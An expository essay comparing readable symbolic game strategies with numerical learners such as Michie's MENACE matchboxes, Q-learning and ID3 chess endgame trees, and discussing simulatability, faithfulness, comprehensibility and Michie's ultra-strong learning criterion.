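# Learned game strategies as explanations: readable rules compared with numerical parameters

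## What it means for a learned strategy to explain itself

Computer programs that learn to play games store what they learn in different forms. Many are *parameter-based learners*, which change numbers in a fixed structure such as a table or a neural network. Donald Michie's matchbox machine of 1961, which learned noughts and crosses by gaining and losing coloured beads, was an early example. The networks that now beat the best human players at chess and Go learn in the same way. Other programs learn a *symbolic strategy*, which is a set of rules, a decision tree or a short program written in terms that people already use, such as "legal move" or "won position".

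Anyone can read the rules of a symbolic strategy, but the rules may not show why the program moves as it does or help people play better. They can also do one of these without the other. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to check both by hand.

### One winning move, described twice

Two players, X and O, take turns marking empty squares on a three-by-three grid, and X starts. A player who fills a row, column or diagonal wins. A full grid without such a line is a draw. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 by rows, so 1, 2 and 3 form the top row and 5 is the centre.

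A *position* is an arrangement of marks together with whose turn it is. A *strategy* (the technical literature often prefers "policy") is a procedure that gives a move for every position the player can meet. The *minimax value* of a position is the outcome when both sides play perfectly from there. Write 1 for a win for X, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Finished games have their value already, and a computer can work backwards from them:

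$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if X is to move}\\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if O is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ runs over the positions one move after $s$. The empty board has value 0, since perfect play always ends in a draw. A player has a *forced win* in a position if they can win however the opponent replies.

Suppose X holds 1 and 3, O holds 2 and 9, and it is X's turn:

| X | O | X |
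|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | O |

Square 7 gives X a forced win. Squares 4, 5 and 8 lead to a draw. Square 6 loses, because O replies on 8 and threatens to finish both 2-5-8 and 7-8-9, and X can block only one of them.

After enough practice, a parameter-based learner might assign a number near 1 to square 7 and lower numbers to the other squares. In Q-learning, a common method of this kind, the number is a *Q-value*, a learned estimate of the future reward from making a given move in a given position. The program then plays the move with the highest number. Someone who looks up the numbers can see that 7 is the best move here, but not why, and learns nothing they can apply to the next position.

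The same move also satisfies a rule that a program learned for X in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020). A *pair* is two marks of one player on a line whose third square is empty. Under this rule, X has a forced win if some move leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none, which means X has two threats at once and O has none.

| X plays | Minimax value | Pairs X then has | Pairs O then has |
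|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The condition about O's pairs makes no difference in this table, but it matters in other positions. Suppose X has 1 and 9, O has 2 and 5, and it is X's turn. X can make two threats by playing 7, but O then plays 8, completes 2-5-8 and wins. X should block on 8 instead and accept a draw.

"Pair" is a *primitive*, a concept that the researchers gave the program in advance. Hocquette and Muggleton (2019), in *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?*, gave an earlier program little more than the legal moves and a test for a finished game, without the concept of a pair. Both programs use *inductive logic programming* (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples and supplied background knowledge. The earlier program learned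 a rule that amounts to making a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor stop you from winning next turn. Both rules are readable and lead to square 7, but the earlier program's rule takes considerably more work to apply, because the reader has to go through O's four possible replies instead of just counting.

### Three questions inside one word

People tend to call the rule "interpretable" and the number not. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers claimed this quality without defining it, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. The complaint has aged well: Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, still found no clear definition for game-playing and similar policies. For learned strategies it helps to ask:

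- Can a person read the strategy and work out its moves?
- Is what the person reads the thing that chooses the moves?
- Does reading it improve the person's own play or predictions?

*Simulatability* is how well a person can work out, from the strategy as written, which move it will make. Lipton's strict version requires that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. He pointed out that this could refer to the size of the whole strategy or to the work behind a single decision, and these can differ greatly. For example, a printed table of the right move for every position in noughts and crosses gives any one move in a single lookup, but it has hundreds of entries and hardly anyone would learn the game from it. Lipton also argued that rules and trees are not inherently readable, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Experimenters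 can test simulatability directly. In the human study of *ReShap* (2026), participants see moments from Atari games along with a written policy and must infer the program's next action.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determines the program's moves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose a commentator explains X's move to 7 with the advice "take the free corner". The advice sounds sensible and gives the right move, because 7 is the only free corner in the diagram above, but the program chose 7 by counting pairs. If X is on 2 and 4 and O is on 1 and 9, with X to move, the pair rule leads X to 5, which wins, while the corner advice leads X to 3 or 7, which lets O win at once by taking 5.

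Researchers often measure how closely an explanation tracks a program by counting how often the two agree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines *fidelity* as the percentage of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action. Low fidelity is good evidence against an explanation, but high fidelity is weaker evidence for it because, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out, two models can behave almost identically while using completely different features of the input. Nobody has a direct test of whether an explanation matches a neural network's internal computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Navigating Disagreement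 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight published criteria in a common notation to compare them.

*Comprehensibility* is how well people can use a learned strategy after studying it. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper on logic programs, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues define it as the mean accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying a program briefly and "without further sight" of it. They based the definition on school reading tests. A participant might see rules that define "grandparent" under the uninformative name "p", along with the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and then have to decide whether p holds between John and Harry, which it does. Comprehensibility differs from simulatability, where the reader may keep looking at the rules.

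A gain in performance doesn't prove that the explanation was true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a chess network is about as faithful as an account can be, but no player would improve by studying it.

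### Rules that run and descriptions written afterwards

A symbolic strategy can be the program that plays the game or a description of another program that does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers programs that learn by trial and reward, lists 88 works on readable policies. The policy is understandable in itself in 54 of them and stands in for another program in the other 34.

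Researchers often fit a small tree or program to imitate a trained network, which is called *distillation into a program*. If the tree then replaces the network, reading it shows how moves are chosen, but if the network keeps playing, the tree only describes the network and may be wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that such descriptions must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. The argument seems right, but it leaves open how large the error is. Jacovi and Goldberg expect some error in any explanation of this kind and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and inputs.

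They are equally wary of claims that a model is "inherently interpretable", which they argue need testing like any other claim. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which language networks weight the words of their input. Many researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

Rules that a program executes explain its behavior much better than attention weights do, but the printed rules can still omit part of how it chooses moves. A reader who has only the rules of Hocquette and Muggleton's program would not know that it plays the first move it finds that fits them, or that it moves at random when no rule applies. When several moves fit, the choice therefore depends on the search order.

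An explanation can differ more from the learned rules when someone puts them into words. Few people read logic programs, so experimenters usually show participants a translation. Ai and colleagues in 2020 turned their learned rules into text and pictures "with manual adjustments". More recently, language models have taken over some of this work. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had an ILP system learn a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, then had language models explain the learned programs in English and grade the results. The experimenters read the best-rated explanations before using any. For one of the three tasks, some high-scoring texts made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, so they would have taught readers something false even though the logic program was still correct.

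A mechanical check can catch some of these errors. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which optionally uses a language model to explain job-scheduling programs, suggests checking that the prose mentions only concepts present in the program and states the direction of each effect correctly. In noughts and crosses, this check would reject "take the free corner", since corners do not occur in the pair rule. It would probably pass "make two threats at once", because that advice uses only the rule's concepts. But the advice omits the condition about the opponent, and a player who follows it as X, with X on 1 and 9 and O on 2 and 5, loses the game.

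### Michie's three criteria

Michie, the builder of the matchbox machine, had a standard for all this in 1988. In a paper on the next five years of machine learning he set out three criteria, which Muggleton and colleagues restate as follows:

- *Weak*: the program's predictions become more accurate as it gets more data.
- *Strong*: the program also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- *Ultra-strong*: the program also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who have studied the training data alone.

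The comparison in the ultra-strong criterion is demanding. People improve at noughts and crosses simply by looking at examples, so improvement by itself earns the program no credit. One group has to study example positions, another group has to study the examples with the learned rule, and both then face new positions. Ai and colleagues in 2020 defined the effect of an explanation as a difference. In simplified notation:

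$$\text{effect} = A_{\text{explained}} - A_{\text{examples}}$$

$A_{\text{examples}}$ is people's mean accuracy on new cases after studying the examples alone, and $A_{\text{explained}}$ is their mean accuracy after studying an explanation of what the machine learned from those examples. The explanation helped if $A_{\text{explained}} - A_{\text{examples}}$ is positive and did harm if it is negative. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation an empirical question.

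By these standards a very strong player can rank low. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning in games, places AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, at the weak level along with most of modern machine learning. None of the criteria tests faithfulness. An explanation from a program that plays by its own symbolic hypothesis will mostly be faithful anyway, but if the hypothesis is translated for the learner, a positive effect shows only that the translation was useful.

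Later definitions of machine learning kept only the weak level. The standard wording, given in Riddle's course notes (1998), is that a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E. P could be the score of people who have studied the program's output, but researchers used the program's own accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues say this was because researchers could easily measure accuracy but had no measure of comprehensibility. Shared collections of test data, which appeared soon after Michie's paper, then made it routine to rank programs by score. Muggleton and colleagues say this gradually favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

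Muggleton and colleagues work on symbolic methods themselves, so they have a stake in this history. Still, their account has some support, since as of 2018 they knew of no earlier documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion to any learning system, even within ILP, where researchers had every reason to want one. Their slides on the work suggest that the test had become feasible partly because Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had made it much easier to recruit participants.

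## Matchboxes and value tables: what the numbers say

Michie's own first learning program met only the weak criterion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) recounts in *Machine Learning Explained* that in 1960 Michie was a lecturer in surgical science at Edinburgh and had little hope of getting time on a computer, so he built his program out of matchboxes. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. Anyone can open the boxes and see everything it has learned, so it is a good test of how much a person can get from numbers alone.

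### How the matchboxes learn

MENACE always moves first. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, gave each position it can face a box of its own, with a drawing of the position on the front. The beads inside stand for moves, with one colour for each square. To get a move, the operator finds the right box, shakes it and tilts it so that the beads roll towards a V-shaped partition at the front. The first bead to arrive decides the move. A move's chance is therefore its bead count divided by the number of beads in the box:

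$$P(\text{move})=\frac{\text{beads of that colour}}{\text{all beads in the box}}$$

Michie treated rotations and reflections of a position as one position, and did the same with moves. If the machine has the centre and the opponent has square 2, seven squares are empty, but the left and right sides mirror each other, so the box needs colours only for squares 1, 4, 7 and 8. The empty board needs only three colours, for a corner, an edge and the centre.

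Michie gives the number of boxes as 287, while most later accounts give 304. Brooks reaches 304 by adding the 1, 12, 108 and 183 boxes for the machine's first four moves. Cox's *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, has the same 1, 12 and 108. It lists 204 positions after six marks, but the second player has already won in 21 of them, which leaves 183. So 304 seems to be the right count of unfinished positions.

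Neither Michie nor Brooks explains the 17 missing boxes. Michie may have left out positions that were already lost. Brooks mentions elsewhere that in 17 positions the opponent threatens two lines and the machine can block only one, and a box would be little use there. The matching number could be a coincidence, though, and Michie wrote that every position had a box.

At the start there are four beads of each colour in the opening box, three in the boxes for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. The operator leaves each box open after using it. If the machine wins, every open box gets three extra beads of the colour it played. A draw earns one extra bead, and after a loss the operator confiscates the bead that the machine played. Here is what one game does to the chance of repeating a move, in the opening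 box and in a fourth-move box with three different moves:

| | Opening box | Fourth-move box |
|:-|:-:|:-:|
| Before the game | 4/12 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| After a win | 7/15 (47%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| After a draw | 5/13 (38%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| After a loss | 3/11 (27%) | 0/2 (0%) |

Michie chose the starting numbers so that later boxes would change faster, because the later a move comes in the game, the more likely it is to be responsible for the result. A box can also run out of beads, in which case the machine resigns, as Scroggs (2015) explains in *MENACE*.

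In *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, Gardner (1962) designed a smaller machine for readers who did not want to collect 300 matchboxes. It plays hexapawn, a game with three chess pawns a side on a three-by-three board. Pawns advance one square or capture diagonally. A player wins by reaching the far row, capturing every enemy pawn or leaving the opponent without a move. Gardner's Hexapawn Educable Robot (HER) moves second and needs 24 boxes, with one bead for each move. The operator changes nothing after a win and removes only the bead for HER's last move after a loss. If HER comes to an empty box, it resigns and the operator removes the bead for its previous move. In Gardner's sample run, HER lost 11 of the first 36 games and played perfectly after that.

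Under HER's method, a missing bead means that the move loses against good play, because the opponent could either win immediately or reach a position where every move had already failed. A remaining bead tells us much less, since the move may be bad but not yet punished by any opponent. In MENACE, even a missing bead is weak evidence that a move is bad, because each loss removes a bead from every box used in that game, including the boxes where the machine played well.

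### What the beads record

Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. Gardner reports that it was soon opening only in the corner and was drawing consistently after 20 games. Michie then played unsound moves to try to trap it, which worked until the machine learned to counter them. He stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

All three openings have a minimax value of 0, so starting in the centre or on an edge is not a mistake. Someone who opened the first box at that point might have concluded otherwise, because the beads reflected how each opening had fared in a few early games against one person, when the machine was still playing its later moves badly.

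Brooks tested how much the opponent matters by simulating MENACE for 4,000 games against each of three computer players. One moved at random, one played perfectly, and the third played perfectly except that a quarter of its moves were random. He then switched learning off and measured the results against all three. He also tried a player that had learned nothing but followed two rules: complete a line if you can, and otherwise block the opponent's line if there is one to block. When neither rule applied, it moved at random. The entries are percentages of wins, draws and losses:

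| Player | Against random | Against perfect | Against 25% random |
|:-|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| MENACE, no practice | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| MENACE, after random opponent | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| MENACE, after perfect opponent | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| MENACE, after 25% random opponent | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
| Two rules, no practice | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

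MENACE learned never to lose to the perfect player by practising against it, but was still poor at beating weaker players. Brooks suggests this is because it never won in practice, so it never collected beads for winning moves. A low bead count can therefore mean either that a move is bad or that MENACE never had a chance to win with it, and a reader can't tell which from the box. The two rules, which fit in one sentence, did about as well against a random opponent as MENACE did after 4,000 practice games against that opponent.

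Brooks could not reproduce the strong play that Michie reported after only 220 games. He suspects that Michie chose his training games carefully and then played more loosely. The large bead counts also resulted from the training history. The simulated machine started with 1,720 beads and sometimes had more than 35,000 by the end, with up to 6,500 of a single colour in one box. Only the proportions of colours in a box affect the next move, but those proportions change more slowly in a fuller box.

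Michie ran into a related problem when he simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, in a version that multiplied the odds of a move. With a multiplier of 2, a win would change odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, raising the chance of the move from 2/5 to 4/7. In two runs against random play, the program never became faultless. Michie thought that the multipliers were too strong and that the program had "jumped to premature conclusions" that it never fully corrected. He then revised it to compare each result with the average of past results, so that a draw strengthened a move if the program had mostly been losing and weakened it if it had mostly been winning. After that change, a reader would need to know the program's recent results to tell what had raised a number.

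### Q-values

Under MENACE's rules, a good opening loses a bead if the machine blunders three moves later. Brooks explains that Christopher Watkins developed Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis to deal with this problem. The program keeps a table with one Q-value for each move in each position, and after every move it makes this correction:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

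Here $s$ is the position, $a$ is the move and $r$ is the reward that follows the move. In a two-player game, $s'$ is the position after the opponent's reply. The *learning rate* $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the game is over, there is no next position, so the term with $\gamma$ drops out.

Muggleton and Hocquette (2019), in *Machine Discovery of Comprehensible Strategies for Simple Games Using Meta-interpretive Learning*, ran MENACE and Q-learning against a program that learns rules. For Q-learning they used a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting value of 1 for every move. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The first time a move loses the game, its value changes to

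$$1+0.3\,(-1-1)=0.4$$

A second loss takes it to −0.02, and further losses bring it closer to −1.

Earlier moves change more slowly. Take again the position with X on 1 and 3 and O on 2 and 9, where square 7 wins for X and square 6 loses. Suppose the program practises from this position against a perfect opponent, and plays 6 in one game and 7 in another. Neither move ends the game, so there is no reward yet, and every move in the next position still has its starting value of 1. Both moves therefore get the same correction:

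$$1+0.3\,(0+0.9\times 1-1)=0.97$$

After one game each, the winning move and the losing move have the same number, and both rank below the squares the program hasn't tried.

With more practice, the values of 6 and 7 move apart. The value of 7 settles at 0.9, which is a win discounted by one turn. The value of 6 would settle at −0.9 if the program kept playing it, but Muggleton and Hocquette's program always played the move with the highest value. With those settings, it permanently stops playing 6 after four losses, when the value has fallen to about 0.76. A reader who took that 0.76 as a forecast would expect a good result from a move that loses by force. The program still plays correctly because it chooses 7, but the error misleads readers about the alternatives.

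Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-values converge on the correct values, and *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a nearly self-contained proof. The guarantee holds only if the program keeps trying every move in every position and its learning rate shrinks suitably. For a program that practises against one fixed opponent, the correct values are the results to expect against that opponent, and these can be much better than the minimax values if the opponent is weak.

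### From a table to a network

Most games have too many positions for a table. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$, according to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*. A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a Q-value for each move. The best-known example played Atari video games at a superhuman level in 2015, and Regehr and Ayoub mention it as a variant of Q-learning.

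The program calculates the same target as before, but it has no table entry to correct. It makes small changes to the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current output:

$$L(\theta)=\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\theta^-$ is a copy that the program updates more slowly so the target doesn't shift with every correction.

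A loss after square 6 would change one number in a table. In a network, it would change weights that also affect the values of other moves in other positions. These shared weights allow the network to produce sensible values for positions that were not in its training games, but updating them can also make correct values wrong. Muggleton and Hocquette found that their deep Q-network generalised only after many games.

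A network may also carry over different knowledge to a changed game than a person would. Brooks wrote in 2017 that programs which had learned a video game could lose all their skill when the screen colours changed, which human players would hardly notice. His hosts at DeepMind told him that year that their champion Go program would have failed completely on an 18-by-18 board instead of the usual 19-by-19. Brooks expected that human champions would adapt.

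### What a reader gets from the numbers

After the machine has had plenty of practice, a reader can open one matchbox, see which move the machine is most likely to make, and work out the exact chance of each move. A row of Q-values also ranks the moves, but it forecasts results too. In the example above, 0.9 for square 7 forecasts a win on the program's next turn. Bead counts don't provide such forecasts, because a move whose colour makes up 60% of the beads in a box may win far more or far less than 60% of the time. Researchers have built displays that show a program's Q-values alongside its moves.

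Neither kind of number shows why a move is good. Brooks thinks the most striking thing about MENACE is that it has no concept of three in a row, the first thing anyone explains to a child learning the game. The machine may learn to complete a diagonal every time in one position without learning to do so in another. "Each matchbox is a kingdom unto itself," he writes. Muggleton and Hocquette make the same objection to Q-tables. MENACE does apply what it learns in a position to its rotations and reflections, but only because Michie worked these out beforehand and gave them a shared box.

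Calling MENACE opaque would still be misleading. In Brooks's version, the whole strategy consists of 1,087 bead counts, each for a known move in a known position. The counts are also faithful by construction, because the machine chooses each move by drawing a bead. A reader can check this by removing the corner beads from the opening box, after which the machine will never open in a corner. The Q-table is just as open to inspection, provided the reader knows that the program plays the move with the highest value.

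A patient reader could even find rules in the boxes. After good training, the boxes in which the machine has two in a row with the third square free should have most of their beads on that third square. The reader could write this down as "complete the line" and teach it to a friend. But the rule would be the reader's summary, and the machine would not be following it. In a box that few practice games had reached, the beads might favour some other square. MENACE therefore lacks generality, although the reader can inspect all of it.

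Unlike a matchbox or an entry in a value table, a single network weight doesn't belong to a position or a move, so a reader who prints out all the weights will find nothing like the opening box to look into. Removing one opening from a network's play would mean changing weights that also affect its other moves. The network can handle new positions, which suggests that its weights capture something positions have in common. That could be what a student of the game wants to know, but reading the weights one by one won't reveal it.

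### Tuning numbers and changing structure

In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a thesis on learning rules for chess endgames, Shapiro (1983) separated earlier programs that tune the parameters of a fixed description from those that change the description's structure or generate new descriptions. This distinction is somewhat different from one based on whether a program learns by numbers. Because the thesis was about acquiring rules, its review left out the first kind. One of these was Arthur Samuel's draughts program from the 1950s, which, as Brooks describes it, learned how much weight to give each of more than thirty measures of a position.

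MENACE and Q-learning are also tuners in this sense. Practice never adds a box or merges two boxes that call for the same kind of move. Training also leaves the structure of an ordinary deep Q-network unchanged, since its designers choose the layers and connections beforehand.

The distinction is useful but harder to apply than it looks. Shapiro's review described BOXES, a program by Michie and Chambers that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, as modifying 225 "production rules", or if-then rules. Each rule gave the direction to push the cart in a fixed range of situations, and learning changed only that direction. By the same reasoning, MENACE has 287 rules of the form "if the board looks like this, play here with these chances". These rules are readable, but each applies to only one position.

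Samuel's program shows the opposite. It learned only numbers, but each was the weight of a measure that applied across many positions, so a draughts player who knew the measures could have learned from the weights which features the program treated as important. How much a reader can learn from a number therefore depends heavily on what the designer attached it to. But tuning can't supply a concept that the designer left out, and no amount of practice would have given MENACE a box for "two in a row". To gain a new concept, a program has to build its own conditions. Shapiro credits the Concept Learning System of Hunt, Marin and Stone (1966) with being the first to do this automatically from examples, in the form of decision trees.

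## Chess endgame trees that were correct but unreadable

In 1978 Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor at Stanford University, tried a chess endgame exercise that Michie had set for a class there. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, says he had brought the exercise from Edinburgh because it seemed too complex to program by conventional means. Quinlan, who had assisted Hunt as a doctoral student in the 1960s, extended Hunt's method of growing decision trees into a program called ID3. ID3 solved the exercise and went on to produce trees for harder endgames. These trees were fast and completely correct, but chess experts could not understand them.

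### How ID3 grows a tree

ID3 receives each chess position as a list of *attributes* rather than as a board. Attributes are properties that a chess player has suggested and a programmer has written code to detect. Each position also has a label, such as "won" or "drawn". The label can come from a player or from an *endgame database*, a table that gives the value of every position with a particular set of pieces. Programmers compute these tables by working backwards from finished games, as in noughts and crosses.

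The program looks for the attribute that best separates the labels. The usual measure is *information gain*. If a proportion $p$ of the positions in a set $S$ are won and the rest are drawn, the *entropy* of the set is

$$H(S)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when half the positions are won and 0 when all the labels agree. An attribute $A$ divides $S$ into subsets $S_v$, one for each of its values, and its gain is the average drop in entropy:

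$$\text{gain}(S,A)=H(S)-\sum_v\frac{|S_v|}{|S|}H(S_v)$$

Suppose there are eight positions, four won and four drawn, in which a white pawn is one square from becoming a queen. In all the wins and one of the draws, White's king can force its way next to the pawn. Those five positions have an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the other three, all draws, have an entropy of 0. The gain is therefore $1-\tfrac{5}{8}\times 0.72=0.55$ bits. An attribute that split the positions into two groups, each with two wins and two draws, would have a gain of 0.

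ID3 puts the attribute with the highest gain at the top of the tree, makes a branch for each of its values, and repeats the process on every branch until the labels agree. Suppose the odd draw is a stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. The finished tree is:

- White's king cannot get next to the pawn: drawn
- White's king can get next to the pawn:
  - stalemate: drawn
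  - no stalemate: won

Shapiro obtained almost exactly this tree for one small part of a real endgame.

With a large database, ID3 starts from a small random sample, grows a tree, and tests it on the remaining positions. It then adds some of the exceptions to the sample, discards the tree, and grows a new one. Michie remarks that discarding the tree shocks many people, who would rather patch a theory than abandon it. A hard problem may take about 20 rounds. A tree with no exceptions in a complete database is correct for the whole endgame. If two positions have the same attributes but different labels, no tree can separate them, and someone has to think of another attribute.

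### "Just a total blackout"

Michie's exercise used the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to recognise positions where the knight's side is about to lose, meaning that whatever it plays, the opponent can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A chess master can see this in a few seconds. Quinlan then extended the problem by one move, so that the rook's side must first find the move that leads to such a position. Michie says masters can take up to half a minute over these positions and occasionally get one wrong.

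Quinlan prepared 49 attributes for the harder problem. ID3 grew a tree with 177 nodes from a training set of 715 positions in 34 seconds. Quinlan also spent months writing the best search program he could for the same task, and the tree ran five times as fast as that program. But Michie writes that a chess master who looked at the tree could make no sense of it, and that the result was "just a total blackout". Michie's laboratory had the same experience with other chess material, and industrial partners had it with trees for finding faults in circuit boards.

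Quinlan accepted this verdict on his own program. *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, by Gaines, quotes a 1991 foreword in which Quinlan retells the story and agrees that such a tree "does not qualify as knowledge". Quinlan relies on Michie's words for what happened, so his account isn't a second observation. Michie doesn't say who the master was, how long they spent on the tree or what they tried to do with it. The master may have found it quite easy to follow a single position from the top of the tree to an answer, but apparently could not find any idea that a player could take away and use.

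One cause of the trouble is visible even in a small case. Gaines prints the tree that ID3 produces for an easier version of the rook and knight problem, with seven attributes. The distance between the rook and the black king matters in several situations, so the tree has to test it in three separate places. Gaines rewrote the tree as a default with exceptions, which fits in one long sentence. The knight's side is safe unless the rook attacks king and knight along one line and two further conditions hold:

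- the knight is three squares from its own king or next to the white king
- the rook is at least two squares from the black king or next to the white king

This is hardly elegant, but a player can see what it is about. The tree contains the same information in scattered pieces.

### The human window

Michie called the range in which people can use a program the *human window*. He used the term in the title of a 1982 paper, the second part of the work whose first part had described MENACE. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino explain the term with the endgame of king and queen against king and rook.

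A program could play this endgame from a table of about four million entries, each giving the best move in one position. As with the printed table for noughts and crosses, a person could look up any move but couldn't memorise the table or see what the moves are for. A program could instead contain only the rules of chess and search every continuation to the end of the game. A person can understand that program completely but can't carry it out, because human short-term memory can't hold more than a few layers of moves and replies.

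Some programs fall between these extremes and use some memory and some calculation. A programmer can group positions that call for the same move, or divide the endgame into stages with their own goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, so that each stage needs only a short search. The human window is the part of this range where a person can understand the method and carry it out. Later experimenters adapted the idea as the "cognitive window", which they could test on people.

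Quinlan's tree was also between the extremes, since it was much smaller than a table and needed no search. But it was unreadable, so compression clearly isn't enough to make a strategy understandable. Van Emden and Vellino require that people be able to understand the criteria for grouping positions, and that requirement matters most.

Michie's interest went beyond chess. Shapiro retells the case of an automated steel mill at Hoogovens in the 1970s, as do van Emden and Vellino. The mill's operators could not follow what the control program was doing. They learned to stand back and intervened too late when things went wrong, and the mill became less productive than mills with traditional controls.

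### Masters against perfect play

Endgame databases also let researchers measure how much experts knew. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a database for queen against rook that defended perfectly. Masters could normally count on winning this endgame with the queen against any human opponent. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, each tried and could not win "in spite of many renewed attempts", according to Michie's report at the time, which van Emden and Vellino quote. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but the database contained only moves.

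John Roycroft, an endgame specialist, claimed to have mastered rook against knight, the same endgame for which Quinlan's tree was unreadable. When Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against a database in 1980, on positions that White can win, he played without error. Roycroft reports this himself in a paper that Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) attached to *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. Since the endgame was well within a human expert's capacity, the tree was opaque because of how it represented the endgame.

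Roycroft next studied two bishops against a knight, which players had believed to be a draw until Thompson's database showed otherwise. He played one round against the database after preparing with almost no access to it, and a second after unlimited access. Michie and Hayes-Michie summarise the outcome as partial mastery.

They then tried an even harder endgame, queen against two bishops, and asked 13 masters and analysts to describe the main features of a 71-move win from the database. Only three replied. One found no special phases in the play. Another compared the queen to a sheepdog and divided the win into parts of 10, 33 and 28 moves. The third placed the boundaries after moves 5, 24 and 60, but added, "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" Three replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that seeing perfect moves isn't enough for even strong players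 to agree on an explanation.

### Splitting an endgame into named parts

Alen Shapiro, who worked in Michie's laboratory, wanted trees that were just as correct but that a person could understand and check mentally. He called this quality "brain-compatible". In the method he developed with Niblett, *structured induction*, an expert divides the problem before ID3 sets to work:

1. The expert lists the properties that matter for the main question, for example whether White wins.
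2. A programmer writes code for the properties that are simple enough. Each of the others becomes a subproblem with a name, and the expert lists the properties that matter for it.
3. When only simple properties remain, ID3 grows a small tree for each subproblem at the bottom, from positions that the expert or a database has labelled.
4. The expert reads the tree and looks for positions that it gets wrong. ID3 grows a new tree from the enlarged set.
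5. The finished tree becomes an attribute, under its own name, for the level above.

For the harder of his two endgames, Shapiro also limited each tree to seven attributes, and the code for each attribute was supposed to fit on one screen.

He began with king and pawn against king, where White wins by getting the pawn to the far side of the board. With Black to move there are 83,622 legal positions. Niblett, acting as the expert, divided them into five subproblems, broadly following a textbook on pawn endings. One was whether the pawn can reach the far side without help from its king. The five trees and the one that combines them have between 7 and 20 nodes each, and together they classify every position correctly. The work took about six weeks, at least half of it on special cases in two of the subproblems.

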